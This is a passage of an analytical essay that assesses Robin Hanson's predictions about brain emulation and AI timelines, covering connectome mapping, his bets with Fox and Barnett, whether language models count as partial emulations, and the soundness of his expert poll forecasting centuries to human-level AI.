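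*The digital sphinx*, a paper in the journal *eLife*, connected a model of a worm's brain to a fly's body and trained the combination with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for getting closer to a goal. The hybrid learned to imitate natural behaviour convincingly. One of the paper's peer reviewers understood its main purpose as dispelling Eon's "grandiose claims". If a model of a worm's brain can learn to move a fly's body, lifelike movement is very weak evidence that a model has captured the brain of a fly, though the experiment doesn't prove that Eon's fly works in the same way.

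In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a much better test, which was to train an insect before scanning it and then check whether the emulation had kept the training. The public accounts of Eon's fly don't describe any such test. Eon hopes to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, according to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*. This seems very unlikely, because only 0.2% of a mouse brain has been mapped at the necessary resolution, and most of that map is still uncorrected.

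### Computing power

Computing has gone much better. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated how many operations per second a human emulation would need at different levels of detail, and when a machine that fast would cost a million dollars. They gave an early date based on trends in supercomputers and a later one based on trends in ordinary computers.

| What the emulation models | Operations per second | Date for a $1 million machine |
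|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their synapses | 10^18 | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 to 2068 |
| The above, plus the chemistry of metabolism | 10^25 | 2044 to 2087 |

Most people at the workshop thought an emulation would need a level of biological detail somewhere in this range. They didn't know which level, so the computing power required was uncertain by a factor of ten million. The fastest computer of 2008 could perform about 10^15 operations per second, the same figure Hanson had assumed for a whole brain in 1994.

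Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neuron models would take about 10^14 operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top AI chip is already fast enough, but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. A human brain has about 1,400 times as many neurons, so scaling up the mouse figures gives roughly 10^17 operations per second and enough memory to fill between 5,000 and 10,000 such chips.

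AI companies already use clusters larger than that. Moving data between the chips quickly enough would be harder than doing the arithmetic, but researchers have run feasibility tests with very simplified neurons at close to the scale of a human brain. If simple models are good enough, the hardware for a human emulation more or less exists, but there is no digital copy of a human brain to run on it. If an emulation needs detailed chemistry, the hardware is still a long way off too.

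### Money and people

The roadmap anticipated this uneven progress. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that computers would improve regardless of interest in emulation, because ordinary customers pay for them, while microscopy and brain modelling depended on research grants. They thought the tasks with hardly any other use, such as handling huge numbers of brain slices, needed the most support.

Brain emulation research has had few people and little money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on its goals. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme to develop tools for mapping connections across whole brains, with $150 million for eleven projects over five years. That averages $30 million a year, whereas a single large AI data centre costs billions. Changes in the agency's priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected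 a Harvard-led project, although its technical work appears to continue.

Like Hanson, Zanichelli and colleagues expect the big investors to arrive late, probably after someone has emulated a mouse. They estimate that a serious mouse programme, which would have to come first, would cost between $100 million and about $1 billion.

### When would the maps reach a mouse and a human?

A rough extrapolation of the dates assumes that the number of neurons in the largest finished map grows by the same percentage every year. The latest point is the fly, with 140,000 neurons in 2024. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as the fly, and a human has about 100 billion, 700,000 times as many as the fly.

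The growth rate depends heavily on where the trend starts. From the worm in 1986 to the fly in 2024, the number of neurons mapped grew 467-fold in 38 years, which is nearly nine doublings, or one every 4.3 years. At that rate, another nine doublings would reach the mouse in about 2062. The worm still held the record in 2008, so a trend starting then shows the same growth in only sixteen years. The fastest trend starts in 2020, when a team mapped about 22,000 neurons in part of a fly's brain.

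| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Mouse map | Human map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986, worm | 4.3 years | 2062 | 2107 |
| 2008, worm still the record | 1.8 years | 2040 | 2059 |
| 2020, part of a fly brain | 1.5 years | 2037 | 2053 |

Two or three data points make a weak trend, and neuron counts understate the work. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but about 10,000 times the volume, and laboratories have to slice and photograph all of it. But nobody was trying hard to map larger brains for much of the period after 1986, so the slowest trend may be too pessimistic. These dates are also only for wiring maps, and an emulation would come later unless someone had solved the problem of cell behaviour by then.

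### Late, or overtaken?

Hanson's forecast of two to six decades runs from 2028 to 2068. Emulation by 2028 looks almost impossible, since that is less than two years away and nobody has emulated a worm. Emulation by 2068 is still possible. On the two faster trends, a human wiring map would arrive in the 2050s, leaving roughly ten or fifteen years to finish the emulation. On the slowest trend, emulation would come at least four decades after 2068.

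His forecast of when emulation would arrive is therefore not yet due, although emulation would now need most of the time he allowed. AI has meanwhile overtaken emulation. Many offices already use large language models for paid work, while the best emulation research can reproduce a few behaviours of a worm or a fly.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed the risk that AI might overtake emulation. They also thought emulation had an advantage as a goal, because people could measure how far away it was, while AI had no clear measure. They were right that the distance to emulation can be measured. For example, we now know that a map of a mouse's brain is 500 times larger than a map of a fly's.

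## What do his bets on emulation say, and do language models count?

Hanson has bet money on emulation at least twice, first against Joshua Fox and later against Matthew Barnett. Fox announced the first bet in *Bets on an Extreme Future*. He apparently wrote it in August 2013, since he describes Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as forthcoming.

### The bet with Fox

Hanson and Fox bet on which kind of artificial general intelligence will dominate first. The bet resolves when machines with at least human-level general intelligence first routinely control more computing power than ordinary humans do. Hanson wins if emulation-based machines control most of the machines' share at that point, and Fox wins if other kinds of AI do. The loser owes whatever $3,000 invested in an S&P 500 fund on the day of the bet has grown to. At a steady 7% a year, that would be about $11,600 in 2033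 or $45,000 in 2053.

Hanson and Fox count human brains as computing power, so the machines have to exceed the computing power of people's brains as well as their computers. This makes the date of the test very uncertain, because Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing a brain needs differed by a factor of ten million. If the computing power under AI control doubled every year, the highest estimate would put the test about 23 years later than the lowest.

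A bet on which kind dominates is also slightly different from a bet on which comes first. Suppose emulations arrive in 2060 and, as Carl Shulman expected, quickly build a superhuman AI that takes over most of the computers. Hanson would have been right about which came first, but he could still lose his bet with Fox.

The bet is void if its terms make little sense by then, for example if nobody can tell whether a machine is emulation-based or which devices control which others. Hanson and Fox said they would tolerate modest ambiguity, and soon added a clause for borderline cases. The clause describes a spectrum from an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain to general algorithms of the sort typical in AI journals at the time. The winner is the person whose end of the spectrum is closer to the actual machines.

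Suppose a company scans a lawyer's brain, gets the emulation working and then spends ten years improving its memory. Most of the emulation's structure would still come from the connections between her brain cells, so Hanson should win. If a company instead reads some neuroscience papers and borrows one idea for a new learning algorithm, Fox should win. It is harder to say who should win if a machine takes a lot from people without copying anyone's brain cells.

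### Barnett, and a reader's longer odds

Barnett, an AI researcher, took the same side as Fox. His bet with Hanson reportedly comes due when the US labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, falls below 10%, from a little over 60% now. That condition is much easier to check than who controls the world's computing power, although the rate could also fall because people no longer needed to work.

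Barnett asked forecasters on Metaculus whether Hanson would win their bet, in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. As of October 2024, 71 forecasters together gave Hanson a 3% chance. A broader Metaculus question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, is about whether emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. Its 429 forecasters put the chance at 1.5% in January 2025, and by October the forecast had fallen to 1%.

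Forecasters clearly think Hanson will lose. The difference between 1% and 3% doesn't mean much, because the questions differ and forecasters have little reason to be careful about small probabilities on something that may take decades to resolve.

Forecasters on Metaculus do think emulation is possible. In October 2025, their forecast for *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, only five years after the end of the range Hanson gave in 2008. They disagree with him mostly about how soon AI that isn't based on emulation will arrive.

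One of Hanson's readers had offered him similar odds long before, probably in 2016. The reader would pay $1,000 if emulations came first, and Hanson would pay $10 if another kind of AI did. Someone who thinks emulation has an even chance should gladly accept, because the bet is worth $495 to him on average. The reader would break even if emulation's chance was about 1%.

The offer depended on agreeing what counted as an em. The reader asked whether an emulated firefighter would count if its makers had removed its fear, pain, need for sleep and all interests except fighting fires. If it didn't, the reader was happy to bet at 100 to 1. Six days later the reader complained that Hanson hadn't answered, and the two don't seem to have settled on a bet.

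An unsigned reply in the same discussion, apparently from Hanson, defined an em broadly as a machine that starts from a working simulation of a particular brain, even if it is then changed substantially. The firefighter would count under this definition. It helps Hanson because he could win with minds that have become very unlike anyone's, but they must still have started from a working simulation of somebody's brain.

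### Are language models partly emulations?

Large language models complicate the contrast between copying people and building AI from scratch. To predict the next clause of a contract, a model has to learn something about what lawyers know and how they write. It also picks up habits that nobody meant to teach it. One could argue that such a model is partly an emulation, although its developers never scanned a brain.

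*Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a cautious version of this argument. It says emulation from first principles isn't happening, but LLMs behave enough like people to suggest that neural networks can reproduce human thinking despite being designed very differently from brains. It proposes training a network with a mostly human-like design on data from brain implants. On this view, LLMs suggest a new way to make emulations but are not emulations themselves.

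*The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* goes much further. It claims that a program that learns to predict human text well enough will end up reproducing the brain's language networks, which generated the text. Its evidence includes a 2022 study by Goldstein and colleagues, who recorded electrical activity from the exposed brains of epilepsy patients and found computational mechanisms in common with language models. The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada also argues that LLMs think more like people than we suppose, in Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026). But two systems that learn to handle the same language may well arrive at some of the same methods, and this is little evidence that one contains the other's detailed structure.

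*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offers a good counterexample. An excellent actress learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. She may become very good at it, but there is no reason to expect her to become drunk. Similarly, an LLM could predict what an angry customer will write without having anything in it that works like the customer's anger.

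This shows that prediction doesn't have to produce a copy, but it doesn't rule out some copying. The actress would have to learn a lot about how drunk people reason, and some of that reasoning might work in her head much as it does in theirs. Researchers can test how far this happens in LLMs.

Hanson does not seem to have claimed that LLMs are partial emulations, though he compared the two in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI. His 2020 bet that GPT models would earn little also suggests he didn't see them as early ems. It would therefore be unfair to accuse him of changing his criteria after the fact, but his defenders also can't say he predicted that LLMs would count as partial emulations.

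### How the clause applies

Under the clause, an LLM is much closer to Fox's end of the spectrum. Its developers start with a neural network whose connections have random strengths, and a general algorithm adjusts those strengths to reduce prediction errors. No part of this process uses the cell connections of a particular brain. The network designs are newer than the bet, but AI journals in 2013 were already full of papers on neural networks that learned this way.

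The best argument on Hanson's side is that a finished model depends on its training text as much as on its algorithm. Without the text it would know nothing, and the text is full of human detail, so a judge might place a trained LLM some way towards the human end. Placing it past the middle would be a mistake, however, because Hanson and Fox defined that end by cell connections. Even if LLMs did reproduce the brain's language networks, those would be features that people share, pieced together from the writing of millions of them.

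Developers now also train models in ways other than predicting the next word, as *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* points out. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement mentions training on computer-generated maths problems and on answers rated by another AI model. The more a model learns in these ways, the less of its ability comes from imitating people.

A model trained on data from one person's brain implant would be harder to judge, because its makers would have copied a particular brain's activity but not its wiring. A commenter on *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* doubted that people would accept such a model as a true em, and compared it to a ghost that stays as the person was at the time of training. If machines like this came to dominate, Hanson and Fox might reasonably call off the bet.

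### Did inherited detail win anyway?

In his accumulated-detail argument, Hanson allowed for "new frameworks" that could transfer detail from old systems, and training on text is arguably one. So he may have been right that the winning machines would inherit most of their detail from people, even though his conclusion that it would come from brain scans now looks wrong.

One of his readers objected that pumps aren't scanned hearts and cameras aren't scanned eyes. An unsigned reply, probably Hanson's, was that a handful of bits can describe what a bird needs to fly, but describing how to make a mind smart takes vastly more. LLMs fit this answer quite well, because their designs are fairly short but they become useful only after training on an enormous amount of text.

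A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions in the 2008 debate, made a similar judgement and gave Hanson the point on human content. The commenter argued that the most useful current systems rely very heavily on imitating human experts, with game-playing programs as an exception. This counts in Hanson's favour, because his premise would have been in serious doubt if a program had become good at law, medicine and programming by practising alone in a simulated world, as some programs did with Go.

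But Hanson was wrong about how machines would get the content. He admired Cyc, Doug Lenat's project to write down common knowledge by hand in a form computers can use. He expected AI to be able to use Cyc long before it could use random human writings, but the opposite happened. He also called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture could create human-level intelligence. LLMs haven't fully refuted that, since none yet does nearly everything people do, but they have come much further by this method than his remark suggested they could.

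It is also disputable how much of the human mind LLMs inherit. According to the essay *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik see LLMs as a cultural technology, like writing, print or libraries. They argue that LLMs can't innovate much because the models have no direct contact with the world. If that is right, LLMs inherit what people have written down but not the abilities that let people discover it. Like a library, they could then hold a lot of accumulated detail without being a partial copy of a human mind.

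Whichever view is right, the argument for emulation left out the cost of the transfer. Mapping the wiring of one human brain would still cost trillions of dollars. Text may carry only a small part of what a brain contains, but a vast amount of human writing was already on computers, where a company could copy it for almost nothing.

### Why nobody has paid

Neither bet is close to its trigger. Current AI systems are not human-level, so the computing power they use doesn't count in the bet with Fox. The bet with Barnett would trigger only if more than five in six of the Americans now in the labour force left it. The economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ended in February 2026, expected participation to stay close to its historical trend until 2030.

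The wording about control could delay a settlement with Fox even after AI reaches human level. When a reader asked what would happen if humans controlled the machines, Fox answered that the phrase only fixes when to check who has won. That is true, but if people keep firm control of the computers, that time might never come, even if LLMs do most of the work and nobody has emulated a mouse. However, the bettors wrote that control need only be exercised "relatively-directly", so an AI that runs a data centre under general human instructions might count.

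Fox also worried that the winner might not be able to collect. People could be extinct by then, or so rich that the money meant nothing, or copied thousands of times. He suggested betting on what people will believe at a later date, when they should know more. One proposal in the comments was to ask twenty respected younger people in 2040 which kind of AI they thought was more likely to come first. On present evidence, Hanson would lose that bet.

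Hanson is at a heavy disadvantage in both of his actual bets. Emulation is so far off that if either trigger comes in the next twenty years, he will almost certainly lose. To win, he needs AI to stall short of human level for several decades while brain scanning and cell modelling keep improving. He was born in 1959 and would be 114 if emulation arrived when Metaculus forecasters expect. He seems to have thought of this, since a reply to another would-be bettor, evidently written by him, offered either to end the bet when one of them died or to commit their descendants to it.

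## How did a poll of experts yield centuries, and is the method sound?

Hanson's main evidence that AI built from scratch would take centuries was his informal poll of experts. He began it in August 2012 at a conference on uncertainty in AI, where the talks made him think about how far the field had come in two decades. He was most impressed by a program that described short videos in sentences, which he considered a hard problem. Human judges rated about 27% of its sentences true, and thought only about 8% described an important event.

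### The question and the answers

Hanson asked people who had worked in a field of AI for at least twenty years how far it had come in the previous twenty. He asked for the answer as a percentage of the distance from where the field stood twenty years earlier to human-level ability. He often also asked whether progress had noticeably sped up.

His own answer, for the parts of AI that use probability, was 5–10% with no noticeable acceleration. He thought progress had actually slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. He kept collecting answers until September 2017, mostly at conferences, workshops and private events.

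He later clarified that people should judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise someone could treat spam filtering as its own field and report great success, even though it would have been a tiny part of anyone's plans for language research in 1992.

| Added | Who answered | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Robin Hanson | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None noticeable |
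| 2012 | A few others at the conference | Not listed separately | 5–10% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Less than 1% | Not reported |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not reported |
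| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint solving | Already past human level at the start | Not reported |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Peter Norvig | Speech recognition and translation | No figure: from "not usable to usable" | Not reported |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early stages of human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
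| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not reported |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster, but only in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already at human level at the start | Not reported |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster, but only in the last five years |
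| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Less than 0.5% | Not reported |

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* has a similar table, which shows that four people had seen acceleration. The introduction above the table states that only one had. AI Impacts probably wrote it before the later answers came in.

Nobody reported acceleration in 2012, but the last three people to comment on the pace all did. They dated it to between 2011 and 2013, about when neural networks with many layers began to beat older methods at recognising speech and images. So by 2016 Hanson had some evidence in his own list that the pace was changing. Three people aren't many, and a few good years might have been another temporary boom, but he had reason to be less confident in 2019 that AI was still in a similar regime.

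### From percentages to centuries

The fractional-progress method extends the past pace in a straight line. If a field covers a fraction p of the distance in twenty years, the whole journey takes 20/p years, and the time remaining is

20/p − 20

If 20 years of progress covered 5% of the distance to human-level ability, the full distance would take 400 years at that rate, with 380 left; if it covered 10%, the full distance would take 200 years, with 180 left. These totals match *The Age of Em*, in which Hanson estimated that half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level. He thought a broadly capable AI would probably take longer, because it would need human-level ability in most subfields.

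AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies the same arithmetic to the whole list and gets a median wait of 372 years from 2020. A 5% answer given in 2012 produces exactly that wait (380 years from 2012), so the median reflects the many people who answered 5%. If the middle answer had been 10% in the same year, the wait would have been 172 years from 2020.

The result is very sensitive to small differences in the answers because the method divides by a small number. Choosing 5% over 10% adds 200 years to the forecast, while choosing 20% over 25% adds only 20. Cardie's answer implies that language processing had 80 years to go, while Husfeldt's implies nearly 4,000 years for explanation. It's hard to believe that anyone can reliably tell 5% of the way from 10%, so the poll is much better evidence that veterans thought there was a long way to go than it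 is for any particular number of centuries.

AI Impacts interviewed Hanson in September 2019 and asked whether he still expected at least a century. He defended the reasoning but gave no new figure. He noted that the poll produces a central estimate and doesn't directly address the chance of an early surprise. To rule out such a surprise, he relied on his separate argument that progress comes in many small steps.

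A few years later, when the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson gave a median date of roughly 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI wouldn't arrive in the next thirty years, and offered to bet on it. This time he argued from AI's very small and slowly rising share of the world's income, and didn't mention the poll.

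Hanson's median of 2150 seems to include emulations, which he still thought a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first. His median for AI built from scratch was presumably later, so 2150 isn't directly comparable to the forecast of two to four centuries. In 2008, he agreed that some kind of machine intelligence would more likely than not appear by 2108. His overall forecast therefore seems to have moved later while AI was improving quickly.

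### Why he trusts the past more than a date

Hanson acknowledges that most AI researchers give much shorter estimates when simply asked for a date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) reports a survey that began eleven days after his 2019 interview. Respondents put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2060, defined as machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them.

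Hanson thinks people shouldn't believe such dates, because they change when the question changes. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) provides good evidence that they do. The median researcher gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 40 years. When researchers were asked first about several specific jobs and then about all jobs, their median for all jobs was 90 years. Another group, asked for the chance of each event within 20 years, said 10% for every task but only 0.01% for every job, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

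Later surveys have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers gave timelines 57% shorter when asked for the year matching a given probability than when asked for the probability by a given year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told to consider only feasibility. If so, a researcher's date depends heavily on how she interprets the question.

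Hanson explains the pattern with construal-level theory, the psychological theory that people think differently about things that seem distant and things that seem close. When something seems distant, people trust simple theories and forget messy details. A new doctoral student may be quite sure that she'll finish her thesis in three years, but if someone asks how much she wrote last year, she'll remember the archive that was closed for months and the chapter she had to throw away. Similarly, Hanson told AI Impacts, a researcher who has worked on one set of problems for twenty years will be very aware of the obstacles that nobody has overcome.

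He thinks veterans are also harder to impress. A newcomer might see AlphaGo, the program that beat the best Go players, and conclude that human-level AI is close, while a veteran can list the assumptions that make Go easier than most real problems. Hanson made the newcomer's mistake himself in 1983, when he was a physics student. He read about dramatic AI demonstrations, decided that machines must be getting close to surpassing people at most kinds of thinking, and left for Silicon Valley.

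This is a strong case against taking direct forecasts at face value, but it doesn't show that Hanson's question is much better. A veteran may remember the last twenty years of her field perfectly and still have no idea how much work remains. To say that the field has come 5% of the way, she has to estimate the whole distance, including the part nobody has travelled. That estimate is partly a judgement about the future, and she could get it wrong for the usual reasons.

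### What happened when more people answered

AI Impacts included a version of Hanson's question in its 2016 survey. Each researcher estimated how far their area had come since they started working in it, as a fraction of the distance from that starting point to software with roughly human-level ability at the tasks the area studied. AI Impacts later extrapolated the 107 usable answers in the same way as Hanson's.

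| Whose answers | Median wait from 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's poll, 2012–2017 | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 years | 2056 |
| People judging machine learning or deep learning as a whole | 32 years | 2052 |
| People judging a narrower subfield | 44 years | 2064 |
| People with less than 10 years in their subfield | 24 years | 2044 |
| People with at least 10 years | 86 years | 2106 |
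| People with at least 20 years | 142 years | 2162 |

The result for everyone, 36 years, is the same as the median when AI Impacts asked for a date directly (40 years from 2016, or 36 from 2020). So the fractional-progress method doesn't automatically produce long forecasts, and Hanson's poll gave centuries largely because of whom he asked.

Hanson made much the same point when AI Impacts contacted him in February 2020. He said he had only included people with at least twenty years in a field, and suggested filtering the 2016 survey the same way. Doing so raised the median from 36 years to 142, which supports him. But only eight people in the survey had that much experience, and their median is still well under half of his figure of 372 years.

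How much experience adds is less clear than it looks, because veterans and newcomers may have given fairly similar percentages and differed mainly in the number of years they divided by. Someone who says their field has come 12% of the way in twenty years implies that it has about 147 years to go, while someone who says 15% after five years implies about 28. Those figures are close to the survey's medians for people with at least twenty years of experience and people with less than ten, if we count from 2016 instead of 2020.

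One explanation is that progress had sped up, so newcomers saw about as much in five years as veterans had seen in twenty. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their area was accelerating, compared with four of the nine people (44%) who answered the question in Hanson's poll. Grace and colleagues found that most researchers in 2023 thought their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it.

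The other explanation is that people may say something like 10% or 15% whenever a field has made decent progress but has a long way to go, without much thought about how long that progress took. The method would then turn the same vague impression into a short forecast for newcomers and a long one for veterans. To separate the two explanations, someone could ask the same veterans about both the last five years and the last twenty. If they gave about the same percentage for both, either nearly all the progress was recent or the percentages meant little. Comparing their answers with results on old tests would help show which.

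AI Impacts acknowledged that the veterans' longer estimates could be the better ones if the recent acceleration was temporary. Hanson believed it was, since he had seen AI booms before. The poll alone can't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't show whether the faster pace after 2011 was temporary or lasting.

The results also depend on which fields are polled. The 2016 survey covered only machine learning researchers, so nobody reported on knowledge representation or analogical reasoning, which were in Hanson's poll. If human-level AI needs separate progress in those fields, the survey's results were too optimistic. If a general learning method can handle them too, progress in machine learning as a whole is the better guide, and the slow progress of the older fields matters little.

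In the 2016 answers, people who judged machine learning as a whole implied a wait for human-level performance twelve years shorter than people who judged a narrow part of it, even though the whole field should take at least as long as a typical part. Hanson would predict this, since people are more optimistic about broad and abstract things. But it means that his own question produces the kind of inconsistency he complained about in direct forecasts.

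### Who was in the poll, and what is 5% of the way?

Hanson's poll has about fifteen answers from people he happened to meet. He never presented it as a scientific survey, and in 2012 he suggested surveying senior experts in other areas. Collecting informal evidence was reasonable when there was hardly any other, but it is fair to criticise how much weight he gave it. He based a forecast of centuries on it in a book and was still defending that reasoning seven years later.

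The answers weren't all independent. Norvig replied after attending one of Hanson's talks, and Hanson recorded him as agreeing with Cardie and Faltings, so Norvig had evidently heard their answers. Asking for twenty years of experience may also select for slow fields. When researchers solve a problem, companies turn the solution into a product and many of the researchers move on, so those who have worked on one problem for twenty years are disproportionately people whose problem is still unsolved. The 2016 survey probably has the opposite bias, because new researchers tend to join the fastest-moving fields.

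More fundamentally, there is no agreed unit for measuring how far a 1992 translation program was from matching a human translator. One expert might count the discoveries still missing, while another might think of the share of sentences a program gets right. A program could translate nine sentences in ten correctly and still be useless for contracts, because the lawyer wouldn't know which sentences were wrong.

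Experts disagreed a lot on what sound like the same topics. Cardie said in 2013 that language processing had come 20% of the way in twenty years, and Kautz said 10% in 2016, though he also noticed acceleration. At those rates, the rest would take 80 and 180 years. Experts disagreed much more about constraints, which are the rules a solution has to satisfy. Faltings and Kautz said computers had already reached human level twenty years earlier, while Rossi said the field had come 10% of the way and was slowing down.

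The experts may have had different goals in mind. A computer can find a school timetable that satisfies a thousand rules much faster than any head teacher, but someone still has to find out what the rules are, such as which teachers refuse to share a classroom. Computers reached "human level" long ago if that means solving the problem once someone has written down the rules, but they had a long way to go if it includes working out the rules. Hanson's requirement that people use the old conception of their field doesn't settle which goal they meant, because researchers in the 1990s could have meant either.

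Norvig's answer shows a different weakness. Going from unusable to usable may be a small step on a scale that ends at human ability, but it is when customers start to pay. A field can therefore have a large effect on the economy while its experts honestly report that it has covered only a small part of the distance. This partly defends the poll against the charge that every commercial success refutes it, but it also makes the poll a poor guide to when AI will start to matter.

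### What does a straight line assume?

Even if everyone agreed on what 5% meant, the forecast would still depend on each later 5% taking as long as the last one. That might not happen even if the experts were right about the past.

An investor who starts with $1,000, earns 10% a year and wants $1 million will have about $100,000, or 10% of her goal, after 48 years. She will reach $1 million only 24 years later, because each year's growth is larger than the last. A straight-line projection from her first 48 years would put it another 435 years away. Whether AI progress speeds up as her balance does depends on what drives it, and its main drivers have grown enormously.

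Critics have used the growth in computing to argue that Hanson's estimate leads to an absurd conclusion and so must be wrong. The computing available for AI research grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before he began his poll. Researchers had that growth when they made the 5% progress the experts reported, so extending their pace for centuries seems to assume that the growth continues too.

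Suppose the price of computing keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, and spending on the largest AI project grows with the world economy at 3.5% a year. After 372 years, computing would be about 10^48 times cheaper and the budget more than 100,000 times larger, so the largest project would have roughly 10^53 times as much computing as at the start. That is vastly more than any plausible estimate of the computation involved in the entire evolution of animal brains, and physical limits would stop the trend long before then.

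Evolution produced human intelligence without engineers or anything like those resources, so it is very hard to believe that people would need so much. If the experts were right about the past, progress on their scale should speed up well before the end.

Hanson doesn't seem to have answered this argument directly, but his other work suggests a reply. He has measured the remaining distance in doublings of the world economy, and put three centuries of AI progress at about twenty doublings. So he apparently accepts that steady progress requires exponential growth in resources. This makes some sense, because problems often get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked how much less progress there would have been if computing had become only five times cheaper over the previous decade, instead of twenty times. The median answer was 50% less. On a logarithmic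 scale, a fivefold fall is about half of a twentyfold one, so the answer is consistent with exponential growth in computing producing steady progress. But it doesn't make 10^53 times as much computing any more believable.

He could also reply that computing power was never the main obstacle. He told AI Impacts that computers had passed the processing power of a mouse's brain some time ago, and a cockroach's long before that, yet nobody had built a machine that could do everything a mouse or cockroach does. He compared the brain to a program with 100,000 lines of code that spends 90% of its time running 100 of them. Someone who understood those 100 lines would know what the program was doing most of the time but would still be missing nearly all of the code.

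This is a good answer to anyone who expects human-level AI as soon as a computer matches the brain's power, but a weaker one to the reductio, which only requires that a gigantic increase in computing would make the missing pieces much easier to find. Hanson came close to granting this in the same interview. He said that with machine learning, a general algorithm might use far more computing than a brain does to search for the right system, which might then need little computing to run. How long the search takes depends on how simple the right system is and how close existing methods are to finding it, and a poll about the previous twenty years provides very little evidence about either.

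He also thought a straight-line projection might be too optimistic, because he expected computer hardware to improve more slowly in the coming decades, which would slow AI down. But the amount of computing that goes into an AI system depends on spending as well as the price of hardware. For several years in the 2010s, the computing used to train the largest models grew about tenfold a year, mainly because companies spent more on it.

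The number of researchers matters too. The median respondent in 2016 thought that half as much research effort over the previous decade would have produced 30% less progress. That is close to a square-root rule, in which four times as much effort doubles the pace. Hanson has cited a similar relationship. Under this rule, research effort that grows by a little over 4% a year speeds up progress by 2% a year, unless the problems also get harder. Hanson thinks they usually do, and the veterans who saw no acceleration in 2012 are some evidence that he is right.

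Their answers can't support a perfectly straight line, however, because even a very slight acceleration makes a huge difference over centuries. Suppose a field has 95% of the distance left and is covering 0.25% a year, which is the pace implied by 5% in twenty years. If the pace then grows continuously at a rate g, the remaining time in years is

ln(1 + 95g/0.25) / g

| Growth in the pace per year | Years left | Progress in the second decade compared with the first |
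|---|---|---|
| 0% | 380 | The same |
| 1% | 157 | 11% more |
| 2% | 108 | 22% more |
| 5% | 60 | 65% more |
| 7% | 47 | Twice as much |

A veteran would probably notice if her field had progressed twice as fast in the second decade as in the first, so "no noticeable acceleration" is evidence that the pace had not been growing at 7% a year before 2012. But it is hard to believe she could detect a difference of 11% or 22% in something as vague as the share of the distance to human ability that her field had covered. Everyone in the poll could easily have missed growth of 2% a year, which would cut the wait from 380 years to 108.

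People who judge progress by what machines can visibly do may also overestimate how much is left to do. A human brain is less than ten times the size of a chimpanzee's, and nearly all of the evolution that led to humans had happened by the time chimpanzees appeared. Yet someone scoring animals on their progress towards science and law would have given chimpanzees a very low mark. Hanson attributes the difference to modest improvements in abilities like watching and imitating each other, which took humans past a threshold where they could accumulate culture. He uses this to argue that intelligence has no grand secret. He may be right, but his example also shows that modest improvements can make an enormous difference once they pass a threshold, which counts against a forecast that assumes the last 5% of progress will look like the first.

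Accelerating progress can still look slow for a long time. A field that started at 0.25% a year in 2012 and kept that pace would cover another 3.5% of the distance to human level by 2026. If its pace grew by 7% a year, it would cover about 6% by 2026 and reach human level in 2059. If the fields in Hanson's poll have advanced much more than 6% since 2012, both paths were too slow.

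## What happened in the fields the experts were asked about?

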